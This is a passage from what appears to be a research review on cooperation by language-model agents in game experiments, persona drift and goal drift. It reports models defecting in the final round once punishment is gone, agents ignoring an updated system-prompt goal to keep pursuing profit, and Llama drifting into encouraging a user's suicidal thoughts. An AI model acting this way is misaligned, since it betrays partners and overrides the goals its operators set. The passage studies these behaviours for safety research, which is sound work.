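| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at almost the same rate in round nine. In round ten, the last, Opus 4.6 cooperated in more than half of its 72 games and Gemini 3 Pro in none of its 61. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference. People cooperate about 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games.

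A collapse in cooperation at the end of a game barely changes the average over the whole game. Gemini 3 Pro's average was 56%, and it would have been about 62% if the model had cooperated as often in round ten as in round nine. Two models can therefore have the same average even though one of them always defects when it can no longer be punished. This matters most when the last step is the valuable one, as with the final payments that GPT-5.6-Sol kept in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*.

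Opus 4.6 cooperated only 56.9% of the time, probably in large part because several of its partners were scripted strategies that defect often. Opus 4.6 rarely cooperates after a defection, so its rate would be well below 100% late in the game even if it reciprocated perfectly. Its rate didn't fall between rounds nine and ten, which is better evidence of its commitment and suggests that it kept following the same rule.

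Affonso suggests that the persistent Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that they mention fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning even in the last round. Affonso also suggests that these models may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. But defecting in round ten takes only one step of such reasoning, and the prompt stated both the current round and the total. An experimenter could ask the model just before its final move whether that move can affect any later payoff. If it answers correctly and still cooperates, it isn't cooperating because it failed to notice that the game was ending.

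The last round is also close to the missing test, a one-shot game with no stated goal, except that the players have a history and a model may want to repay a partner who treated it well. In that round, the Gemini models showed no willingness to give something up for a partner, while three of the four large Claude models showed considerable willingness.

An instruction can affect the last round too, as the agreeable description did for GPT-5 in the experiments by Sakai and colleagues.

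### Rules that make cooperation pay

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested the opposite change in incentives. They took one-shot dilemmas in which recent models nearly always defected and added one of four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. They still told every model to maximize its own points.

With repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, each player gets a new partner every round but sees a record of what that partner did before. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners behaved.

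A mediator is a third party that players can let decide for them. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then always earns at least as much as defecting, and it earns 2 instead of 1 if the partner also delegates.

A contract transfers points between players depending on what they do. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator must give that cooperator 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0. Cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

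The models had to propose and vote on the mediators and contracts themselves. The table shows average payoffs, where 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% is the payoff from universal cooperation. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score well become more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
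| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediation worked best, partly because one well-designed proposal can be enough for the whole group. The models did not always benefit equally. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114%, more than it would have got from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting.

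Repetition and the simpler form of reputation differ mainly in whether the partner stays the same, and changing partners reduced the payoff from 59% to 32%. Models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet, so a good reputation did little to encourage cooperation, and giving models more information made the results worse. A deployed agent that deals with many strangers is in a situation much closer to the reputation games than to repeated rounds with one partner.

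When the game was repeated, the models hardly reacted to changes in the chance of another round between 70% and 90%. A selfish player needn't react to those changes either, so this result doesn't show that the models have a stable disposition to cooperate. Against a partner who would defect forever after one betrayal, cooperating earns 2 points a round, while defecting earns 3 once and then 1 a round. Cooperating therefore earns more in total whenever the chance of another round is above 50%. Testing whether the models still cooperate when defecting earns more would require a chance below 50%.

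Under the contract above, cooperating is the more profitable move, so it isn't evidence of a cooperative disposition. Individual gain and equilibrium strategy were common justifications in the models' reasoning, which mostly supports this reading. Tewolde and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they call their approach "morality-agnostic".

Still, a model can respond to incentives and also have a cooperative disposition. People sign contracts with partners they would have treated fairly anyway, and while the contract is in force an observer can't tell them from people who would cheat without it. The difference appears when the contract ends. Affonso's last round similarly removes the incentive that repetition provides, and Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro behaved differently in it after nine rounds in which both had mostly returned cooperation. Contracts could be tested in a similar way by having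 the players play once more, knowing that the contract has expired. Tewolde and colleagues tested models with and without contracts, but not the same pair of players before and after a contract ended.

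## Does cooperation trained in one game carry over to others?

A model has a cooperative disposition only if it also cooperates in games it wasn't trained on. Piche and colleagues trained their Advantage Alignment agents separately for each game, which leaves open how those agents would play a new game. Tennant and colleagues tested transfer by training Gemma2-2b-it on only the iterated prisoner's dilemma and then having it play four other games.

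### Three rewards and one move

Their version of the dilemma pays each player 4, 3, 1 or 0, and they compared three basic rewards. The rewards' names come from moral philosophy, where deontological theories judge an act by rules and utilitarian theories judge it by total welfare.

selfish reward = own points

deontological reward = −3 for defecting after the opponent cooperated, 0 for any other move

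utilitarian reward = own points + opponent's points

Suppose the opponent cooperated in the last round and cooperates again now. The model's two possible moves then earn these rewards:

| Reward | Model cooperates | Model defects |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0 | −3 |
| Utilitarian | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Selfish plus deontological | 3 + 0 = 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

On each move, the combined reward in the last row is higher for playing tit-for-tat. Defecting always earns one extra point, but it incurs a penalty of 3 if the opponent cooperated on the previous move. The agent trained on this reward learned to avoid defecting against cooperators, and it defected about half the time overall.

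The selfish agent learned to defect almost always, even though its training partner played tit-for-tat. Against that partner, steady cooperation earns 3 points a round and steady defection earns 1. Each reward counted only the current round's points, so the training probably did little to reinforce moves that would earn more points in later rounds.

### Four unfamiliar games

Tennant and colleagues then tested the agents against an opponent that moved at random. They kept the prompt format, changed the payoffs, and replaced the action words "action1" and "action2" with "action3" and "action4". The table shows the two players' combined points. The last two columns are averages calculated from the payoffs, assuming the opponent cooperates half the time.

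| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect | Average if the model cooperates | Average if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

The deontological agent kept its norm in all five games and almost never defected against an opponent that had just cooperated. It mostly defected when its opponent had just defected, so its play was close to tit-for-tat.

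The utilitarian agent almost always cooperated, whatever the opponent had done and whatever the payoffs were. In the first four games, cooperating earns the pair at least as much as defecting would, so an agent that always cooperates behaves the same as one that maximizes the total. The two should behave differently only in defective coordination, but the agent kept cooperating there too, which earns the pair an average of 1 point a round when defecting would earn 4. The agent was rewarded for total welfare but seems to have learned to cooperate regardless. Tennant and colleagues suggest this happened because cooperating was always the best way to raise the total in the training game.

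### A rule or a word?

A further test kept the original action words but swapped their meanings, so that "action2" now meant cooperating. The selfish agent kept choosing "action2" and so looked very moral, while the morally trained agents looked worse. A model that worked out its move from the payoff table would have switched words. A model that only copied its opponent's last word would also have passed, because copying is tit-for-tat whatever the words mean. So the agents had at least partly learned to prefer a particular word.

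The good results with "action3" and "action4" don't fully remove this doubt. In training and in the main tests, the cooperative option always had the lower number and came first in the payoff table. An agent that had learned to pick the first option would therefore have looked cooperative in every game. When Tennant and colleagues reversed both the rows and the columns of the table, the selfish agents cooperated more than the moral ones. Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference.

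The agents also kept their habits on prompts that contained no payoffs. When a prompt mentioned only a game and the other player's last move, the selfish agent defected more often than chance after the other player cooperated. This might be selfishness spreading from narrow training, in a much milder form than in emergent misalignment, or it might be the same preference for certain words. When the options were cleaning the house with a flatmate and leaving the flatmate to clean alone, the agents chose more randomly, although the moral agents still leaned towards helping.

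According to *MoralReason* (2025), the test games are too similar to the training game to show that the moral framework generalizes. The swapped words are a more specific reason for caution. A better training setup would randomize the words and their positions in every game, so that the model could identify the cooperative option only from the payoffs.

Tennant and colleagues also tried to compare training with instruction by telling the untrained model to care about the same moral values. With this instruction, the model was no better at giving a valid answer than without it, so the comparison failed.

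### Replacing a selfish strategy

In another experiment, the model trained on the selfish reward for 500 episodes, long enough to learn to defect, and then on the deontological or the utilitarian reward for another 500. Cooperation rose again but did not reach the level of agents trained on moral rewards for all 1,000 episodes. The agents that switched to the utilitarian reward also varied a great deal from run to run.

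Tennant and colleagues report that in the later tests these agents played similarly to the ones with purely moral training. They also report that the purely moral agents had lower moral regret, which is the gap between the best possible moral reward and the reward an agent earned. Some of the selfish strategy may therefore have survived, or the second phase may have been too short.

Further training can largely remove a selfish strategy from a small model, which is encouraging for developers. But nothing in the method favors moral strategies over selfish ones. The experiment didn't test selfish rewards after moral ones, which would have shown how easily training can remove cooperation.

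### Two utility functions for GPT-4o

Tennant and colleagues' agents answered with a single action word and no reasoning. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026), the training examples spelled out the calculation behind each choice. Lu and colleagues trained two GPT-4o agents, each on 400 examples of a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. One agent was modeled on what economists call *homo economicus*, who is purely selfish, and the other on *homo moralis*, who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

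selfish utility = E(x, y)

moral utility = (1 − κ) · E(x, y) + κ · E(x, x)

Here x is the agent's own strategy, y is the strategy it expects from its partner, and E is the average number of points it would earn, given an equal chance of moving first or second. In E(x, x), the partner uses the same strategy as the agent. The weight κ (kappa) sets how much this moral part counts, and Lu and colleagues chose 0.5.

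Take a game with payoffs of 90, 65, 25 and 10. The training examples assumed that partners behave like people in an earlier experiment: 33% cooperate when moving first, 28% return cooperation, and 11% cooperate after a defection. Two strategies then compare as follows:

| Strategy | Selfish utility | Points if the partner does the same | Moral utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 39.3 | 25 | 32.2 |
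| Cooperate first, then only return cooperation | 31.8 | 65 | 48.4 |

The selfish agent should defect and the moral agent should cooperate. Lu and colleagues mostly kept games in which the right choice for one of these agents differed from what an agent that was altruistic or disliked inequality would choose.

They then tested both agents on new payoffs and on two games that were not in the training examples. In the trust game, an investor can hand over money, which grows, and the trustee either returns a share or keeps everything. In the ultimatum game, one player offers an equal or an unequal split of 100 points. The other player can reject an unequal offer, and both then get 10.

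| Choice | Untrained GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperate when moving first | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Dilemma: return cooperation | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Dilemma: cooperate after a defection | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust: invest | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust: return a share | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum: offer an equal split | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum: accept an unequal split | 92% | 56% | 49% |

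In the training game, the agents differed sharply in how they responded to cooperation. The moral agent also responded to the payoffs, which an agent with a plain habit of cooperating would not have done. In a game with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, it cooperated only 32% of the time after the other player had cooperated. The pair earns 100 points in that game if one player defects and the other cooperates, but only 90 if both cooperate, so splitting the roles scores higher under the moral function.

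The selfish agent often acted against its own interest in the other two games. A selfish trustee should always keep the money, but the agent returned a share 55% of the time, and did so more often when it gave up more points. When returning a share earned it 50 points, it did so 40% of the time if keeping everything would have earned 80, and 82% of the time if keeping everything would have earned 90. In the ultimatum game, it rejected every 85–15 split, taking 10 points instead of 15. Untrained GPT-4o accepted that split 54% of the time, so training for selfishness made the model less selfish here. The moral agent accepted it only 2% of the time, although rejecting an offer is never optimal under its function either.

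These errors don't depend on what the agent expects from its partner, because the second player already knows the first player's move. In other errors, the agent's actions don't match its stated beliefs. In the dilemma with payoffs of 90, 65, 25 and 10, the selfish agent opened with cooperation every time, even though its stated beliefs implied that it would earn more on average by defecting (55.6 points) than by cooperating (36.4). It put the chance that a partner would return cooperation at 48%, and the chance that a partner would cooperate after a defection at 47%.

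Lu and colleagues suspect the training data, which contained many games where cooperating first was the selfish agent's best choice. The agent opened by cooperating in all 18 test games, so it may have learned that the first answer is always the same, even though it had seen the full calculation 400 times. Gemma seems to have learned a similar shortcut, a preference for one word.

Lu and colleagues also described the two types in the system prompt of GPT-4o without fine-tuning. They conclude that prompting changes only surface behavior, because both descriptions produced high cooperation with little sensitivity to the payoffs. But the prompts contained no formula or worked examples, while the fine-tuned agents had learned from hundreds of examples. A fair comparison would put the same material in the prompt. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in these games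 by default, apart from accepting offers in the ultimatum game.

### Cars and prices

The two agents also answered questions about self-driving cars. Asked how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to buy a car that sacrifices its passengers to save more pedestrians, the selfish agent gave 20 if a family member was on board and 87.5 if a coworker was. Untrained GPT-4o gave 66 and 71, so the moral agent's similar answers, about 66 and 67, are weak evidence that training made it impartial. Training clearly changed only the selfish agent's answers, and the change was not plainly selfish, since its willingness to buy a car that protects its passengers was 0 with a family member on board.

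In a pricing game, two copies of an agent sold competing products for 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47, and the two would have earned the most if both had charged 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, all the agents charged more than 1.47; untrained GPT-4o charged the most and the moral agent the least. When the prompt encouraged undercutting, the moral agent often charged slightly less than 1.47. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that moral preferences may lead to more competitive behavior.

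The moral function predicts the opposite: *homo moralis* should collude more than *homo economicus*, because if both firms charged the same price, each would earn the most at 1.93. Training on the dilemma did affect behavior in the market, but the agent didn't carry over the function that generated its training examples. It may have learned a loose idea of acting decently, which here would mean sparing customers high prices. The pricing game also shows that a claim about cooperation needs to specify who benefits, since cooperating with a rival firm raises prices for everyone else.

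### From games to moral choices

Written stories are a harder test of transfer than other payoff tables. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained three larger models on the prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat opponent. One version rewarded only the model's own points, and another added a moral reward for its moves, based on Tennant and colleagues' method. The models then chose among four actions in each of 30 stories on topics such as corruption and whistleblowing. Scores range from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less harm, deception and selfishness.

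| Model | Untrained | Own points only | Moral reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.072 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.065 |

The largest model improved only slightly, and the 9B model got worse after moral training. After training on one game, the 27B model's accuracy on 200 yes-or-no questions from a standard ethics test fell from 78% to 66.5%. Its answers were still readable, so the drop reflected worse judgments. But the same training made the 27B model much more resistant to prompts that assigned it an amoral character.

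A larger experiment with 205 stories supports the idea that the moral content of the reward matters. Gemma-2-27B scored 0.060 before training, 0.041 after training with the moral reward for moves, and 0.045 after training with a reward for the quality of its written moral reasoning, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged. After training with random rewards, it scored between 0.058 and 0.062.

The result for the reward on moves is puzzling, though. The 27B model already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds, so that reward applied in only 10 of 3,040 training samples. In nearly all the others, the model was rewarded for its own points, and that reward alone had no such effect. Singh proposes that rare but consistent rewards can still steer training. The random rewards can't test this explanation because they were given on every sample, which makes them a proper control only for the reward on reasoning.

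The choice of training game may matter as much as the reward. In *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, training on purely numerical games with no moral language reduced a model's harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive environments with unrelated content. The effect appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, not after training on reciprocity between two players, and only when the difficulty of the environment suited the model's ability.

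One possible explanation is that a model can do well in a two-player game by copying its partner's last move, a habit that is useless in a setting without a last move to copy. In a public goods game, the model has to weigh its own contribution against the effect on several others, which is closer to what avoiding harm requires elsewhere.

Singh's results don't fit this neatly, because the score fell by about a third, from 0.060 to 0.041, after training on a two-player game. However, the tests differ, and amoral characters also appeared in a quarter of Singh's training games. The "up to 35%" figure is the best case, and a relative reduction can be large when the untrained model rarely does harm, as in Singh's case.

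### Training on arguments

The largest transfer effect comes from training on arguments for cooperation. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a team version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which five agents discuss each move and then vote. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on arguments that a larger model, Kimi-K2, produced in five stories about topics such as climate policy and vaccines. In stories left out of the training, a team of five trained agents cooperated 95.6% of the time, compared with 24.8% for untrained agents. Fine-tuning on general reasoning problems gave only 31%, so the increase depended on the content of the examples.

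Hsing and colleagues then moved the trained model to Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents on a grid need both sugar and spice to live. Agents trade in pairs, and either side can break a deal after agreeing to it. Every agent's prompt cast it as a self-interested exploiter. The trained population completed trades in 91.5% of its encounters and the untrained one in 21.6%. Old age, rather than starvation, caused 85% of deaths in the trained population and 13% in the untrained one.

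An untrained population with a neutral prompt reached only 34.8%, so the exploiter instruction doesn't explain most of the gap. But agents in Sugarscape need trade to survive, and a purely selfish agent with good judgment would keep most of its deals too. The training may have made the agents better at reaching agreements without making them more willing to give something up. Their view of themselves also barely changed, moving from −0.8 to about −0.75 on a scale from −1 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure altruism).

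In a public goods game, adding four trained agents to a group raised the untrained members' contributions by about a quarter. This increase measures the trained agents' influence on others, not their own generosity. In the other direction, an agent that Hsing and colleagues trained on arguments for defection cut cooperation in a group of Llama-3.1-8B agents from 62% to 13%.

Hsing and colleagues found that training a small model worked better than giving the same model a cooperative prompt in every mix of agents they tried. However, a single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent with a cooperative prompt raised its team's cooperation more than a single trained Qwen agent did. A strong model with a prompt can therefore be better than a weaker trained model at getting others to cooperate.

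Hsing and colleagues kept only training examples in which the player cooperated whatever the opponent had done, and they removed any reasoning based on retaliation. The model learned to keep cooperating after a betrayal, the weakness that Piche and colleagues' training was meant to prevent. In Sugarscape, the trained exploiters traded only with copies of themselves. Adding a few untrained exploiters would show whether that weakness also carries over.

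## Does an instructed character last through a long interaction?

A system prompt stays in the context throughout an interaction, but the text after it keeps growing. As it grows, a model may gradually depart from its assigned or usual character, which is called persona drift. Most research on drift measures a model's language, tone or expressed preferences. Of the studies in this section, only *The Memory Curse* counts cooperative choices, and its models had no instruction to be cooperative. The other studies can show that some instructions weaken over an interaction. That is a reason to worry that an instruction to cooperate would weaken too, but none of these studies measures whether it does.

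### Fading attention

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. For example, one might be told to reply in French and the other to sound joyful. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, and scored the new answer with a short program such as a language detector. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. Llama 2 also began to follow its partner's instruction, even though its input included only the partner's replies and not the instruction itself. In a game, this would be hard to distinguish from reciprocity, since both make a model act more like its partner.

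Li and colleagues suspected that the models were paying less attention to the prompt. To produce each new token, a model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If all tokens got equal weight, a 200-token system prompt would receive 10% of the attention in a 2,000-token context and 0.2% in a 100,000-token one.

The network calculates attention weights from the content of the tokens, so the weights aren't equal, and a distant but relevant instruction can keep a large share. When Li and colleagues tracked the prompt's share in one part of the smaller Llama 2 7B, it stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. Equal attention would produce a smooth decline regardless of who was writing. They attribute the pattern to the model's own text staying close to what its context already contains, while the other speaker can bring in something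 new.

The evidence that fading attention causes drift is incomplete. The drift scores came from one model and the attention measurements from another. Artificially increasing attention to the prompt made models follow it better, with less damage to their other abilities than two alternative remedies. But extra attention might strengthen an instruction even if something other than fading attention had weakened it.

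### Reminders

Much newer models also lose an assigned character. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four models rated the student's visible symptoms from 0 to 54. The researchers tried several corrective prompts, either on a fixed schedule or whenever the ratings showed drift.

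| Corrective prompt | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona again, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona again, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

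For the specific instruction, a separate model compared the student's recent behavior with its behavior at the start and wrote a few sentences about what to correct. The 87% figure covers only the period after the second rating, when corrections could begin to work. Over the whole conversation, the average still fell by 7.7 points with correction, compared with 19.9 without it.

Giving the model a corrective prompt only when it showed signs of drift had no overall advantage over giving prompts on a fixed schedule. The effect of each prompt also wore off quickly, partly because the program showed it to the model for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, ratings changed by less than a point across intervals with a prompt and fell by about five points across intervals without one, though the intervals without one also include the steep decline at the start.

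For a cooperative agent, a specific correction might be "your partner has cooperated for three rounds and you have defected twice" rather than "remember to be cooperative". Leins and colleagues did not test anything like this, though it seems promising. The student may also be unusually hard to sustain, because these models are not normally distracted or disorganized. An instruction to cooperate might last longer in a model that already cooperates by default, although the instruction would then add less.

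In an older experiment, reported in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had pairs of models discuss 36 personal themes. Across nine models, the larger ones drifted more. Giving personas to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which had both drifted badly, did not clearly reduce the drift.

Conversation topics may help explain why size mattered. Two of the ten main topics in the small models' answers were about being an AI, compared with none of the large models' main topics. A model that invents personal details, such as a childhood and a mother, has more to keep consistent than one that keeps explaining that it is a program.

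### The trained assistant drifts too

Choi and colleagues assigned no persona when they compared nine models, so the drift they found was in each model's default character. A chatbot gets its usual helpful manner from training, so training a character into a model doesn't by itself prevent drift.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this default character in the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and had it answer the same 240 questions in every role. They recorded the model's average activity in each role and as its usual assistant, then subtracted the average over the roles from the assistant average. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it shows how assistant-like its current activity is.

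They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about AI self-awareness.

Conversation length alone doesn't seem to cause this movement. The latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Models could also return to their normal range. In one conversation, a series of practical questions brought Qwen back after it had taken on the role of a criminal information broker.

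To limit the movement, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues used activation capping, a form of activation steering that acts only when a model has moved too far:

new h = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, v is the axis (with length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ (tau) is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10 and the position is 6, the minimum is −4, so the formula adds 4 units along the axis to reach 10. If the position is 12, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same.

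Capping several layers at once cut harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama when prompts were written to change the model's persona, and it did not lower their scores on tests of ability. The researchers tested capping on long conversations only by replaying a few individual cases. In one, Llama's replies had gradually come to encourage a user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, its reply treated those thoughts as a sign of serious distress.

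The axis measures how assistant-like a model is. Neither the conversations nor the harmful requests tested whether the model would give something up for a partner. Capping also keeps a model near its default character, so it could weaken an instructed character that differs from the default.

### Long coding sessions

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions in which people worked with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. At various points they copied the context, asked the model a personal question in the copy, such as which programming language it liked best, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the model the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure.

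Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the usual assistant, which tends to say it has no preferences). The drift gap is the rating after filler minus the rating after the real session. In a session with 1,242 user turns, the gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of 23 models from 10 organizations. It was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.28 for GPT-5, and essentially zero for Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. In a September 2026 extension on other sessions, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

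The change usually came early, so "drift" is a slightly misleading word for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step of the agent's work and 0.84 after 1,500. Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first measurement and then shrank slightly. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect. The models seem to have reacted to having real work in their context, rather than changing gradually over time.

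This may also explain why context compaction didn't help. When its context fills up, a coding agent replaces older material with a summary, but that summary is still about coding work. Over 169 compactions, the average gap changed by only −0.03.

Restating the instruction was much more effective. These are Claude Sonnet 5's average ratings with different insertions:

| Inserted text | Rating (0–3) |
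|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Unrelated exchanges of the same form | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| Reminder and a formatting example, once | 2.91 |
| Reminder before the session and again before the question | 2.99 |

The single reminder still worked about 100 messages later. However, it told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, which comes close to dictating the answers that earn a 3. The experiment shows that models still follow a clear instruction late in a session, but it's weaker evidence that their earlier character has returned. The effect of restating the session's original goal faded towards that of giving no reminder.

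The size of the drift is also uncertain. When judges from five model families rated Sonnet 5's answers across the 57 sessions, the average gap ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 depending on the judge, so they disagreed even about its direction. They agreed more about which models drifted most. A Claude agent produced the transcript in the main comparison, so 19 of the 23 models were continuing the work of another company's model. Ding and colleagues did not test how far any of the 23 drifts in a session it had produced itself.

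### Is coding safe or not?

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues found that coding kept models close to their usual character, while Ding and colleagues found drift in coding sessions. The difference in length, 15 turns in the first study and thousands of steps in the second, can't explain much of this disagreement, because the drift often appears within 25 steps.

The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. Llama-3.3-70B was stable in both studies. They differ on Qwen3-32B, which stayed assistant-like in the short coding conversations but had a positive drift gap in all 57 long sessions, averaging 0.47.

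The studies' different measures probably matter most. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity while it answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding with a personal question. In the Assistant Axis experiments, a model's position on the axis depended heavily on the latest message. Qwen could therefore act like an ordinary assistant while coding and still talk about itself differently when asked.

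Ding and colleagues also steered Qwen back along the Assistant Axis after a coding session. Its position recovered, but the rating of its answers fell by 0.24. The two measures evidently track different things, so the findings don't contradict each other. Choosing a move from a payoff table is more like a coding task than like a question about favorite languages, so it might be less prone to drift. Neither study tested this.

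### The partner's influence

Another model can change how a cooperative agent behaves over a long conversation. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When two copies of the same model debated, their replies settled into a style typical of that model, whatever the topic, even when neither copy had a side to defend.

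In debates between different models, each tended to move towards its partner's style. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 Nano shifted easily towards its partners' style. Ko and Geiping also describe an extreme case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. In at least 90% of conversations between two copies, the models moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols with almost no words.

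Models can thank each other without giving anything up, and a model that picks up its partner's phrasing may still choose its own moves. An experiment could pair a model instructed to cooperate with a selfish one that strongly influences its partners, then check whether the instructed model treats a new partner worse.

Some of the imitation may come from how a program stores the conversation. If two models share one transcript, a model can lose track of which lines are its own. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, relabelled the transcript for each model, marking that model's messages "self" and the other's "partner". This reduced drift in all three models they tested, and human checkers found no remaining cases of a model echoing its partner. Unclear labels in a game history could similarly lead a model to mistake its partner's defections for its own.

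### Goals and inherited habits

Goal drift is closer to cooperation than speaking style is, because researchers measure it by what an agent does. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals over more than 100,000 tokens. Every agent drifted to some extent. The evidence suggested that the drift came from pattern-matching, a growing tendency to repeat what was already in the context.

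Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. The agent runs an investment fund and has to maximize profit, while news and messages from stakeholders press it to choose low-emission companies. Their score comes from the money in the right and the wrong stocks:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right − wrong) / total

A model with 80% of its money in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift score of 0.2 (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6, where 0.6 is the difference between the two shares). GPT-4o Mini drifted over 30 steps, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, stayed at about zero.

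That resistance often failed when the newer models took over from GPT-4o Mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction, although the goal was still in the system prompt. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini reliably returned to the goal, and GPT-5 Mini needed an explicit statement in the system prompt that the whole budget counted, including stocks it already held.

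A model's earlier actions can also outweigh a new instruction. Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profit for 15 steps and then edited the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Sonnet 4.5 usually switched too when it could reason first.

These results suggest that the content of an interaction history matters more than its length. A cooperative agent that takes over a negotiation from a selfish one might continue the selfish behavior. But the main test instructed agents to maximize profit and pressured them to protect the environment. Departing from an instruction doesn't always mean becoming more selfish, so goal drift can't be used as a measure of lost cooperation.

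### Cooperation with a longer memory

*The Memory Curse* measured cooperation itself, in games of up to 500 rounds. Two or three copies of a model played together, with a 99% chance of another round each time. The prompt asked them to aim for the best long-term reward, and most of the experiments had them reason before each choice. The researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. These are the cooperation rates in the public goods game:

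| Model | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 99.2% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 82.6% | 63.1% | 45.8% |
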